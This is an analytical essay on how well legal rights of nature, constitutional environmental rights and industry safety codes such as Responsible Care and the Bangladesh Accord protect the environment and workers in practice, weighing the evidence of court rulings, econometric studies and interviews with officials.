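But some failures were not caused by a lack of capacity. A licensing agency can refuse a concession and a mayor can turn away a dredging barge without soldiers or a budget. Inviting the guardians to meetings also takes few resources, yet in 2018 the follow-up committee found that all the agencies had left them out. Jorge Iván Palacio, the judge who wrote the ruling, blames corruption and a lack of political will. Penalties might well have changed these decisions, even if they could not have cleared the river of illegal miners.

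Colombia's other famous ruling of this kind suggests how enforcement by a weak state can go wrong. In 2018 the Supreme Court recognised the Colombian Amazon as a subject of rights and ordered the government to halt deforestation. Security forces responded to the order with raids that fell mainly on poor farmers, who were the easiest to catch, while the people who profited most from clearing the forest largely escaped. In October 2021 a court held the region's mayors in contempt and threatened them with sanctions, but illegal deforestation continued.

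### Gains in participation and law

The Atrato communities did gain influence. They persuaded agencies to hold meetings in the basin and to plan around local farming seasons and traditions. According to *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems*, from Inside Climate News, one community leader says institutions no longer decide about the territory from a desk in Bogotá, and considers this one of the ruling's greatest achievements. Not every agency has changed, and the communities have to keep pushing, but the environment ministry now works more closely with them.

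Colombian courts extended the Atrato ruling's approach to other ecosystems, including the Amazon. Richardson and Bustos counted at least fifteen more after those two, and *Can Western water law become more 'relational'?* puts the number of recognised rivers in the dozens. This shows that judges found the idea persuasive, but not that it protects rivers.

A bill introduced in August 2023 would have written the Atrato's rights into statute, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. Political support has since become less certain. In June 2026 Colombians elected Abelardo de la Espriella president after he campaigned on expanding oil and gas production and shrinking the government. The river's main protection depends on ministries he controls.

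### Bangladesh's rivers and the Whanganui

Bangladesh made a government body the sole guardian of its rivers. In 2016, Human Rights and Peace for Bangladesh sued over illegal building and landfill along the Turag River in Dhaka. In 2019, the High Court Division of the Supreme Court declared every river in the country a legal person and named the National River Conservation Commission as their guardian. It also issued 17 directives. One gave the commission 30 days to remove illegal structures from the Turag, and others barred people who had seized river land from bank loans and public office. An industrial defendant appealed, and in 2020 the directives lost their binding force.

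In 2022 the commission had 48 officers and about $400,000 a year for about 1,400 rivers, or less than $300 per river. It can advise other agencies but cannot evict anyone or cancel an industrial permit. A survey costing about $2.8 million, seven times the commission's annual budget, listed 37,000 people and companies occupying river land. The commission could have embarrassed the offenders by publishing the list, but decided not to.

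The evidence of results in Bangladesh comes mainly from documents and six interviews by Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues, not from measurements of the water before and after the ruling. Alison Dyke, who co-wrote the report, says that officials have cleared informal settlements from the riverbanks. Enforcement affected poor people first, as it did in the Amazon.

New Zealand's Whanganui River got its rights through a negotiated settlement, which Whanganui Māori and the Crown agreed in 2014 and Parliament made law in the Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017. The settlement strongly influenced the Atrato judges. The Act makes the river a legal person and sets out who may exercise its rights and how. Two guardians act in the river's name, one chosen by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The Crown also put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health.

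These guardians therefore began with money and statutory powers that the Atrato's community guardians lack. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues studied the Whanganui only through published literature. They describe the Act's design but give no measurements of water quality or wildlife, so their study doesn't show whether the river is healthier as a result. Any improvement would also be hard to credit to the guardians alone, because the government had agreed to the terms in advance and no armed groups were mining the riverbed.

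## The right to a healthy environment in constitutions

Far more countries have given environmental rights to people than to forests or rivers. May (2021), in *The Case for Environmental Human Rights*, counted 84 of the 193 UN members whose constitutions expressly grant a right to a healthy environment. Portugal's, adopted in 1976, is the oldest still in force. About 50 countries had such a right by the mid-1990s and 76 by 2014. The UN General Assembly also recognised the right in July 2022, but its resolution is not legally binding.

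Broader definitions give higher totals. The economist Chris Jeffords found at least one environmental provision in 125 of 198 constitutions as of 2010. About 20 of those constitutions weaken the provision, typically by calling it a guide for policy rather than enforceable law.

Some courts have inferred the right from other rights, such as the right to life. A UN expert listed 18 countries where this had happened, but May checked the cases and found only six countries where courts do so regularly. Higher courts had reversed some of the other rulings, and later judges had ignored many of the rest. A Nigerian court ruled against gas flaring in a case against Shell, but nobody enforced the decision.

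All of these are substantive rights, meaning rights to an environment in a certain condition. Procedural rights let people obtain information about the environment, take part in decisions or go to court. Breaches of procedural rights are usually easier to prove, because it is easier to establish whether a ministry released a report than whether a river is healthy. But officials can respect every procedural right and still approve a mine that damages the environment. *Procedural Environmental Rights and Environmental Justice* (Gellers and Jeffords, 2015) counted 72 countries with a substantive right, 19 with a right to environmental information, 12 with a right to participate and 16 with a right of access to justice.

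### Effects on the environment

Some countries protect the environment well without a constitutional right to a healthy environment. In 2012 neither the United Kingdom nor Iceland had one, yet they ranked ninth and thirteenth of 132 countries on the Environmental Performance Index, which Yale and Columbia universities publish.

The lawyer David Boyd found in 2012 that 116 countries with environmental rights had a smaller average ecological footprint than 34 without them. The footprint estimates how much land and water a country's consumption uses. But Boyd compared only the averages of the two groups, and people in poor countries consume less regardless of their constitution.

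Jeffords and Minkler (2014), in *Do Constitutions Matter?*, tried to separate the effect of the right from the effect of being the kind of country that adopts it. Their outcome measure was the Environmental Performance Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100. Ecosystem measures such as forest loss, overfishing and carbon emissions make up 70 percent of the score, and health measures such as child mortality and sanitation make up the rest. The scores drew on data from 2000 to 2010. Jeffords and Minkler counted only rights that existed by 1999, so a country's good record in those years could not have caused it to adopt the right. Their main comparison covers 71 countries.

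That still leaves a selection effect, because voters who care about nature may demand both a constitutional right and cleaner rivers. To deal with it, Jeffords and Minkler used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a country more likely to adopt the right but has no other connection with its environment. The method has two steps. The first predicts whether country *i* has the right (E) from the instruments (Z) and from control variables (W) such as income and the rule of law:

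Eᵢ = π₀ + θZᵢ + γWᵢ + uᵢ.

The second step replaces the actual right with the predicted one, Ê, and estimates how the environmental score Y depends on it:

Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁Êᵢ + αWᵢ + εᵢ.

If the instruments are valid, β₁ is the effect of the right itself, because voters' love of nature has no influence on the prediction.

Jeffords and Minkler used three instrumental variables. The first is the number of constitutions that already had an environmental provision when a country wrote its own, since drafters copy from one another. The second is the number of rights the constitution contains from a list of eight other social and economic rights, such as the right to primary education. The third is the age of the constitution or of the environmental provision, whichever is younger.

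| Outcome (points out of 100) | Simple comparison with controls | With instruments | With instruments and continent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 2.7 | 6.8* | 6.0* |
| Ecosystems | 3.8 | 9.1* | 8.9* |
| Environmental health | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

An effect of 6.8 points would be large, close to a fifth of the gap between the best and worst countries in the sample. With the margin of error, though, the range is wide, from roughly 2 to 11.5 points.

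The estimate is believable only if the instruments are valid, and there are reasons to doubt all three. Jeffords and Minkler themselves question the last, the constitution's age, because a young constitution may belong to a young country that has had less time to develop environmental policies. When they used age as an ordinary control variable instead, their results weakened.

The first instrument partly reflects when a country wrote its provision. Many constitutions of the early 1990s followed the collapse of communism, which also closed heavily polluting factories and so would have helped the environment even without a new right. Controlling for continent only partly solves this problem. The second instrument may have a similar problem, because a government that promises many social rights may be more willing to regulate business in general. The instruments passed a standard statistical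 test, but it mainly checks whether they give consistent results, so it can miss a flaw they share.

It is also surprising that the instruments more than doubled the estimate. If greener countries are more likely to adopt the right, the simple comparison should exaggerate its effect, and the instruments should lower the estimate. Perhaps countries with worse records adopt the right more often. May cites research by Joshua Gellers which found that countries with poor protection of civil liberties are more likely to put environmental rights in their constitutions. But the larger estimate may also reflect something other than the right. The study is therefore some evidence that the right helps, but weak evidence of how much.

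*Environmental Rights in the Asia Pacific Region* also found strong improvements in ecosystems among countries with environmental rights. Those results are preliminary correlations, so they too may reflect which countries adopt the right rather than the effect of adopting it.

### Effects of procedural rights

Gellers and Jeffords asked whether procedural rights add anything to substantive ones. They compared access to clean water and sanitation, and carbon dioxide emissions, across up to 214 countries. In countries with a right to environmental information, access to water was 4.4 percentage points higher in cities and 13.4 points higher in the countryside. The right to participate made no clear difference. The results for access to justice were mixed, and countries that combined it with a substantive right had slightly less access to water in cities.

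Rural access to water was 9.4 points lower in countries with a substantive environmental right, although their carbon emissions were lower too. Poverty could explain both results, since poor countries tend to have fewer water pipes and burn less fuel. The main comparison did not control for income, and Gellers and Jeffords acknowledge that omitted factors of this kind may have distorted it. When they added more controls, the apparent harm from substantive rights shrank and in some cases disappeared.

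The finding on information could have a similar explanation, especially as it rests on only 19 countries. It is also unclear how a right to see environmental records would bring piped water to a village. Gellers and Jeffords suggest that information may help people use their other rights, but they call for case studies to find out.

How long a right has been in force may also matter. They cite another study by Jeffords, which followed 190 countries from 1990 to 2012 and found that access to clean drinking water was better where environmental rights had been in force longer. It found little sign of the same pattern for sanitation.

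### Rights with organisations behind them

Governments break many constitutional promises besides environmental rights. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), Law and Versteeg compared the rights in each country's constitution with the government's conduct. According to the blog post *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*, the worst scores went to countries that promised a great deal and delivered little, with Sudan last and Zimbabwe just above it. Uganda was not among the worst 25 despite its bad record. A government that promises little cannot score very badly on this measure, however it behaves, so a country could improve its score by deleting rights from its constitution.

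Law and Versteeg found that governments were less likely to uphold social, economic and group rights than civil and political freedoms. This is a bad sign for the right to a healthy environment, which has more in common with the rights to health and water than with the right to vote. Regime type and civil conflict also strongly predicted whether a constitution was a sham.

Versteeg and Adam Chilton then studied why some constitutional rights are better protected in practice than others. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) tested six political rights and distinguished those that people exercise through an organisation from those they exercise alone. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) extended the work to more rights. For each right, they compared countries with and without it, then compared countries before and after adopting it. The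 rights to form unions and political parties and the freedom of religion were associated with better protection in practice. Free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and healthcare were not.

*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* explains that a government controls the police and the army, so it can ignore a constitution unless doing so would damage it politically. To inflict that damage, citizens must first agree that the government has gone too far, which is hard when people disagree about, say, which limits on speech are acceptable. They must then act together, although each would be safer staying at home.

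A trade union helps with both problems. Its leaders can tell members that a new law violates their rights, and members who consider striking know that others will join them. The union also does not need members who care about constitutional law, because workers join for better pay. Free speech has defenders too, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, but they depend on people who support the cause for its own sake. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down but cannot stop a determined one.

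Linos (2021), in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, reviews the book favourably but questions parts of the theory. Newspapers defend free speech, schools defend education and hospitals defend health, so the line between the two kinds of right is less clear than it looks. Linos also doubts that a vague clause can do much to help people agree on when a government has broken it. A country may have put union rights in its constitution because it had a powerful union movement. Such a movement would probably have protected its members anyway, and comparing countries before and after adoption removes only part of this selection effect.

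If Chilton and Versteeg are correct, the right to a healthy environment is at a disadvantage because people can enjoy it without joining an organisation. Like free speech, it depends on groups formed specifically to defend it. It should work best where an existing organisation has its own reasons to protect a place, as the municipality and the scientific station did at Los Cedros.

Adding more rights may not help either. Chilton and Versteeg's (2025) data from 1946 to 2018 suggest that new constitutions with many rights protect people less well in practice than those with fewer. Yet their survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile found that the public sees no downside to extra rights.

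### Pennsylvania's dormant amendment

A Pennsylvania court left an environmental right in the state constitution but took away nearly all its force. The right comes from a 1971 amendment, which gives people a right to "clean air, pure water" and the preservation of the environment's natural and scenic values. The amendment also declares public natural resources "the common property of all the people, including generations yet to come" and requires the state, as their trustee, to conserve them.

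In the first major test, opponents of a road-widening scheme in Wilkes-Barre sued because it would take land from a public park. In *Payne v. Kassab* (1973), the Commonwealth Court, which hears cases against the state, ruled against them and set out three questions for future cases: whether officials had complied with the relevant environmental statutes, whether they had made a reasonable effort to minimize the damage, and whether the harm so clearly outweighed the benefits that going ahead would be an abuse of discretion.

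The first question made the amendment depend on the laws it was supposed to stand above, so officials could satisfy the court by obeying a weak statute. The other two questions let a project go ahead if officials had made some effort and the balance of harms and benefits was at all debatable. John Dernbach, who worked as a lawyer for the state's environmental agency in the early 1980s, recalls that people who used the amendment to challenge the government hardly ever won.

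The agency had put up posters of the amendment in its offices. Ziaja (2026) recounts in *Why Constitutional Environmental Rights Don't Matter* that seeing the words every day led Dernbach to write a series of articles arguing that courts should treat the amendment as law. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court cited his work when it revived the amendment decades later.

By then the state was in a natural gas boom. A 2012 law required towns to allow drilling even in residential areas, and several of them sued. In *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down central parts of the law. Only three justices based their decision on the environmental amendment, so their reasoning did not bind other courts. In 2017 a majority adopted much of it in a case brought by the Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation. The court rejected the 1973 test and held that the state must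 manage its public resources as a trustee would. The state therefore had to spend royalties from gas wells in state forests on conservation, although it had been using some of this money for its general budget.

The amendment's wording had not changed since 1971, but lawyers had worked out a better argument, and drilling had given towns and environmental groups a strong reason to use it. This fits Simmons's view that citizens can put a neglected promise to use many years after a government makes it. The difficulty of repealing a constitutional amendment also helped, because an ordinary statute might not have lasted four decades. But a right protects nothing while it goes unenforced, and Pennsylvanians could not recover what they had lost before 2013.

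### Montana and the *Held* case

Montana's constitution of 1972 lists "a clean and healthful environment" among people's inalienable rights. It also requires the state and every person to maintain and improve the environment, and tells the legislature to provide for enforcement. Courts paid little attention to these provisions until 1999, when the Montana Supreme Court ruled that the right was fundamental and that judges must apply their strictest standard to any law that limits it. Hawaii adopted its right in 1978, but its Supreme Court did not rule until 2010 that people could enforce it without further legislation, a decision that surprised even lawyers who worked in the field. The delay was 42 years in Pennsylvania, 27 in Montana and 32 in Hawaii.

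Much of the dispute in Montana has been about a statute, the Montana Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The legislature weakened the act in 2011, and the state Supreme Court struck down those changes in 2020. The legislature also restricted agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions and climate change in their reviews. Sixteen young people sued, and at trial they presented evidence that the state was warming faster than the global average. The judge found that more than 80 percent of Glacier National Park's original 146 glaciers had disappeared.

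The young people won *Held v. Montana* at trial in 2023 and again in the Montana Supreme Court in 2024. The court held that the right to a clean and healthful environment includes a stable climate, and that the restriction on climate reviews was therefore unconstitutional. Although the legal principle is broad, complying with it requires little of the state. Agencies have to consider emissions, but the court did not order them to deny a permit to any coal mine or power plant.

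The legislature responded by rewriting the act again in 2025. Agencies must now assess the greenhouse gases that a fossil fuel project emits directly, but can leave out those from burning its coal or gas elsewhere. Lawmakers also declared that reviews under the act exist to inform decisions and are not grounds for denying a permit. The state could therefore comply with much of the ruling by producing an extra document. This is close to Chilton and Versteeg's image of a speed bump. The court can strike down each new restriction, but someone has to sue each time, and the challenge to the 2011 changes took until 2020.

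### What officials notice

Few of the decisions that affect the environment end up in court. Officials make most of the others when they issue permits, inspect sites and set limits on water use or fishing. Ziaja interviewed 11 current and former officials in Hawaii and Montana, most of whom worked on water or fisheries. They included scientists, lawyers, board members and deputy directors, and each interview lasted one to two hours.

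None of the 11 mentioned the right to a healthy environment until Ziaja asked about it, although they brought up other laws. Some did not know it existed. One Montana official said the provisions "don't cross anyone's mind" when the agency makes decisions. Another explained that the state's water law lists the criteria for granting a water right, and that staff consider only those criteria. The constitutional right seemed too vague to act on. In Hawaii, some officials thought that people should protect the environment because they value it, whatever the constitution says.

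Ziaja interviewed eleven people, found partly through one another's recommendations, and they cannot represent two state governments. New York and Pennsylvania declined to take part, so the study doesn't cover officials in the state where courts had most recently revived the right. The interviews took place in 2022, before the *Held* rulings and before Hawaii agreed in 2024 to decarbonise its transport system in a settlement with another group of young plaintiffs, so staff might now be more aware of the right.

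The interviews contradict Jeffords and Minkler less directly than they seem to, because a constitutional right can affect officials who have never heard of it if it leads legislators to pass better statutes. Boyd found that 78 of 92 countries with a right to a healthy environment had written it into major legislation. American states may also gain less from such a right than most countries would, because federal laws on air and water pollution already apply to them. But Ziaja's findings are evidence against the idea that a constitutional right will change how officials think, and a reason to doubt an effect as large as 6.8 points.

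Another part of Hawaii's constitution, the public trust doctrine, does influence officials' daily work. Under it, the state holds water in trust for everyone, and staff at the water commission said they consider this in every decision. Before issuing a water permit, they go through a checklist that includes traditional Hawaiian uses. State law requires board members to attend training on Native Hawaiian rights, and other staff can attend during working hours. Environmental groups also sue when they think the state has neglected its duty. Officials therefore do pay attention to a constitutional provision when it has been turned into a procedure and outsiders monitor whether they follow it.

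Hawaii also has an example of organised people holding up a project without winning in court. Astronomers built several large telescopes on the state's mountains in the 1990s, and one former official recalled that nobody testified against them. By the time the state approved another on Mauna Kea, the mountain had become a symbol for the Native Hawaiian sovereignty movement. The state Supreme Court upheld the permit, but protesters blocked the road and the project stalled.

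Organised groups can also work against the environment. Hawaii's aquatic resources division wanted to limit the number of boats at Molokini, a protected marine area. Tour operators had well-paid lobbyists, and the legislature passed, almost unopposed, a bill restricting the division's power to manage the operators. The governor vetoed the bill after meeting with an official, but the division ended up with a voluntary programme instead of the binding rules it had planned.

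The officials said politics and money shaped their work far more than the constitution did. Hawaii's water commission regulates fresh water throughout the islands with about 20 staff, all based on Oahu, and less than $3 million a year. Supervisors in the two states generally thought they needed 30 to 50 percent more staff. Montana's legislature had told agencies to cut their operating budgets by 5 percent in three or four consecutive sessions, and one agency there paid its staff about 85 percent of the market rate. One Hawaii official said the division was a couple of years behind in entering its monitoring data, and there were too few enforcement officers to act on violations.

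## Industry safety codes: Responsible Care and the Bangladesh Accord

Where government agencies have too few inspectors, an industry can offer to police itself. Two industries did so after disasters. American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed there in 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people. The chemical companies graded themselves and faced little risk of punishment, whereas the clothing brands accepted independent inspectors and agreed that the unions could take the brands to arbitration.

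### A code without outside checks

Bhopal damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group in the United States, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

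*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members of Responsible Care accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the code. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

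A code like this invites free-riding, because if the other members clean up, a company benefits from the industry's better image whether or not it cleans up too. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two related problems. In adverse selection, companies with bad records join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. In moral hazard, members make less effort once they have the label, because outsiders cannot see what they do. Decoupling is therefore especially tempting here, as the code itself makes good and bad companies harder to tell apart.

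Defenders of such codes reply that peer pressure can partly replace penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where executives could embarrass companies that lagged and engineers could exchange advice. Some economists also argue that a few large companies will cut pollution even if others free-ride, because they would lose the most if the code failed and the government imposed stricter rules.

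### Emissions under Responsible Care

King and Lenox tested these ideas with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of companies in the code grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities. Each chemical counted in proportion to its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic weighed as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business:

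relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and industry.

The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than the others, and dirtier for their size and industry. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The code may not have been the cause, because members may have owned plants that were harder to clean up. King and Lenox therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for permanent differences between companies. The result pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. This test is weak, however, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

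Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in these years, but progress sped up after 1990 only among non-members. Members improved at about the same rate as before. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the code look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped mainly by directing public attention to the companies outside it.

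Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt with the selection effect more directly, using instrumental variables as Jeffords and Minkler did. One set of instruments came from a company's other plants. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow has more reason to join the code, but this pressure should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The other set, which also worked for single-plant companies, used whether a company belonged to the trade association before the code existed and how popular the code was in each branch of the industry.

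They found that joining the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The result depends on the assumption that cleaner technology does not spread easily between a company's plants. It also seems sensitive to the data and method. An earlier draft covering 2,735 plants found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most tests, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. The evidence that the code failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

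Other voluntary programmes have done better. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite Khanna and Damon (1999) and Bi and Khanna (2012) as evidence that such programmes can be quite effective. Both studies examined 33/50, in which the US government asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, 33/50 had numerical targets that outsiders could compare with public data.

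Responsible Care also seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that the code improved members' safety. This is plausible because a company bears much of the loss from its own accidents, which cost the industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on its neighbours. Explosions are also much harder to hide than routine emissions.

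The industry eventually accepted outside checks. In 2002 an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that the old codes had been replaced with a new management system and that a security programme with third-party verification had been added. By 2005 every member needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of chemical accidents. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so neither study can show whether certification reduced pollution.

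King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The nuclear industry had both. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so free-riding was less of a problem to begin with.

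### A contract with the unions

Campaigners had proposed a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh's garment factories before the Rana Plaza building collapsed on 24 April 2013. Gap helped to draft it, but in October 2012 decided to rely on its own factory monitoring instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. The collapse changed many brands' position, and the first companies signed the Accord less than three weeks later. Essex Court Chambers (2018) describes the decision to sign by H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladesh's garments, as a tipping point. The initial signatories included 40 brands, and the number of brands reached 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions signed for the workers.

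The contract differed from the chemical code at almost every step.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | The 2013 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Management practices, with targets set by each company | Factory repairs by fixed dates |
| Complaints | Informal pressure from other members | Formal charges by unions; a confidential channel for workers |
| Measurement | Self-assessment | Independent inspections and published reports |
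| Decisions | A board of chemical executives | A committee of brands and unions, then arbitrators |
| Cost to a company | Largely its own choice | Up to $500,000 a year in fees, plus help with repairs |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | An award that courts can enforce |

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) obliged each brand to disclose every factory that made its clothes in Bangladesh, and to require full inspections and repairs at factories that together produced at least 65 percent of its volume there. The remaining factories got an initial inspection, and any found to be high-risk also had to make repairs.

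The Accord's steering committee hired the chief inspector. It had three union members, three company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The inspector could not work for a company, union or factory while in the post, and the committee could not interfere with inspections or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to send each report to the factory, the workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publish it within six.

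Brands then had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs on schedule. If a factory refused to cooperate, brands had to give it notice, then a warning, and finally stop buying from it. Workers kept their jobs and regular income for up to six months if their factory closed for repairs. They could also refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think was unsafe.

Some factory owners might be unable to pay for repairs, so the contract required brands to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. Brands could also offer loans, invest jointly or pay for the work themselves. For the first two years, they had to maintain their orders from their main suppliers, as long as this was commercially viable. They funded the inspections and training in proportion to their production in Bangladesh.

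If a brand broke the contract, a union could bring a charge, which the committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, where private judges issue a final ruling. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the ruling, so the unions did not have to rely on courts in Bangladesh. The garment workers' unions could enforce the contract themselves because they were parties to it, whereas the Atrato's community guardians could only press agencies to act.

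### The two arbitration cases

IndustriALL and UNI first used this power in 2016, when they began cases against two brands in July and October. They argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers complete repairs on time nor ensured that the suppliers could afford them. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that when the unions filed the second case, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and every one had at least one unresolved high-risk hazard. Some lacked fire alarms, sprinklers or fire doors.

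The committee had already failed to resolve the charges. In one case, its three union members found that the charge had merit and its three company members disagreed. The brands then argued that the unions could not go to arbitration, because the contract allowed an appeal only from a committee decision and a tied committee had not made one. If they were right, the companies' representatives could have blocked any charge by voting together. The tribunal rejected the argument in *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and let both cases proceed.

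*The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes other defects in the arbitration clause, which did not specify where the arbitration would take place, who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, or which country's law applied. The brands agreed to fill the first two gaps, but a more hostile opponent might have used them to delay the case.

The unions also wanted to name the brands publicly, while the brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret and warned of irreparable damage to their reputations. The tribunal published basic information about the cases, which let other companies see that the contract could be enforced. It kept the brands' names confidential, partly because the Accord kept the links between brands and particular factories private. The brands therefore still risked a financial penalty but avoided much of the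 damage to their reputations, because shoppers could not tell which brands were involved.

The first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018, before the tribunal ruled on whether either had broken the contract. The second agreed to pay $300,000 to a fund for workers and $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. The Permanent Court of Arbitration reported in *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) that both brands had met their settlement terms by June 2018.

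The threat of a ruling may have sped up repairs. One supplier's completed repairs rose from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent in the year after the unions filed the second case, though many other suppliers remained near 50 percent. These figures come from the unions, which had an interest in showing that their case had worked. The approaching deadline for all repairs could also explain some of the increase.

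Arbitration was slow and expensive. The first case took two years from filing to formal closure. The unions had to deposit €150,000 towards the costs of the two cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), and their lead lawyers worked for free. A small Bangladeshi union probably could not have brought these cases on its own.

### Repairs, and a comparison with the Alliance

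By January 2018, Accord inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 fire, electrical and structural hazards. Factories had fixed 83 percent of those identified in the first round of inspections. But four months before the final deadline, only 500 factories, fewer than three in ten, had finished at least 90 percent of their repairs. The 83 percent figure also counts every hazard equally, although a missing sprinkler system is more dangerous than many smaller defects.

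These figures are better evidence of compliance than the chemical companies' self-assessments, because independent engineers checked the repairs. They do not show how many repairs owners would have made without the Accord, because there is no comparison group like the similar plants outside the code that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used. After 1,138 deaths, other buyers and the government were also pressing for safer factories.

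The closest comparison is the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up in July 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But unions were not parties to the agreement, so they could not take a member company to arbitration. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs.

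The Alliance's figure looks better than the Accord's 83 percent, but it is from almost a year later. The Alliance also covered fewer than half as many factories, and several hundred factories supplied brands in both schemes, so some of the same repairs count towards both results. Each scheme could also raise its average by dropping suppliers that refused to cooperate. The Alliance's members may have worked harder because campaigners kept comparing them with the Accord. The repair rates therefore do not show that binding arbitration sped up repairs, and the Alliance's record suggests that inspections and the threat of losing orders can get many repairs done without arbitration.

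The schemes differed more in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed after five years, although some of its members continued through a smaller successor called Nirapon. The Accord's brands and unions signed a new agreement each time the old one ran out.

### The Accord since 2018

Nearly 200 brands joined the second Accord, which took effect in June 2018 and was to last until May 2021. It corrected the main defects in the arbitration clause by naming The Hague as the seat, the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the administrator and Dutch law as the governing law. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) explains that it also provided for an earlier handover to a national regulator if a committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the International Labour Organization and the government unanimously agreed that Bangladesh was ready.

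In June 2020 a new private body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Factory owners, whose buildings it inspects, share control of the council with brands and unions. This gives the owners a reason to cooperate, but it makes the inspectors less independent than they were under the 2013 contract.

Labour groups then campaigned to keep the brands legally liable. In August 2021 brands and unions announced the International Accord, a binding 26-month agreement (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*, 2021). They extended the programme to Pakistan in January 2023. In November 2023 they renewed the Accord for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more, and added a separate Bangladesh Safety Agreement.

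The International Accord had 300 signatory brands by September 2026, more than any earlier version. Together they buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, an average of roughly $87 million each. Even the original maximum fee of $500,000 a year would be less than 1 percent of that average. Repairs cost more, but factory owners bear much of that expense. The low cost to brands may therefore explain the Accord's survival just as well as its enforcement provisions do.

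Workers have filed more than 4,000 health and safety complaints since 2013. Some have won back their jobs or received maternity pay or compensation for injuries. In November 2025 the International Accord announced that it would also accept complaints about issues such as wages and severance pay, starting with 1,000 factories. By February 2026 it had put this expansion on hold, pending a slower rollout approved by the council's board.

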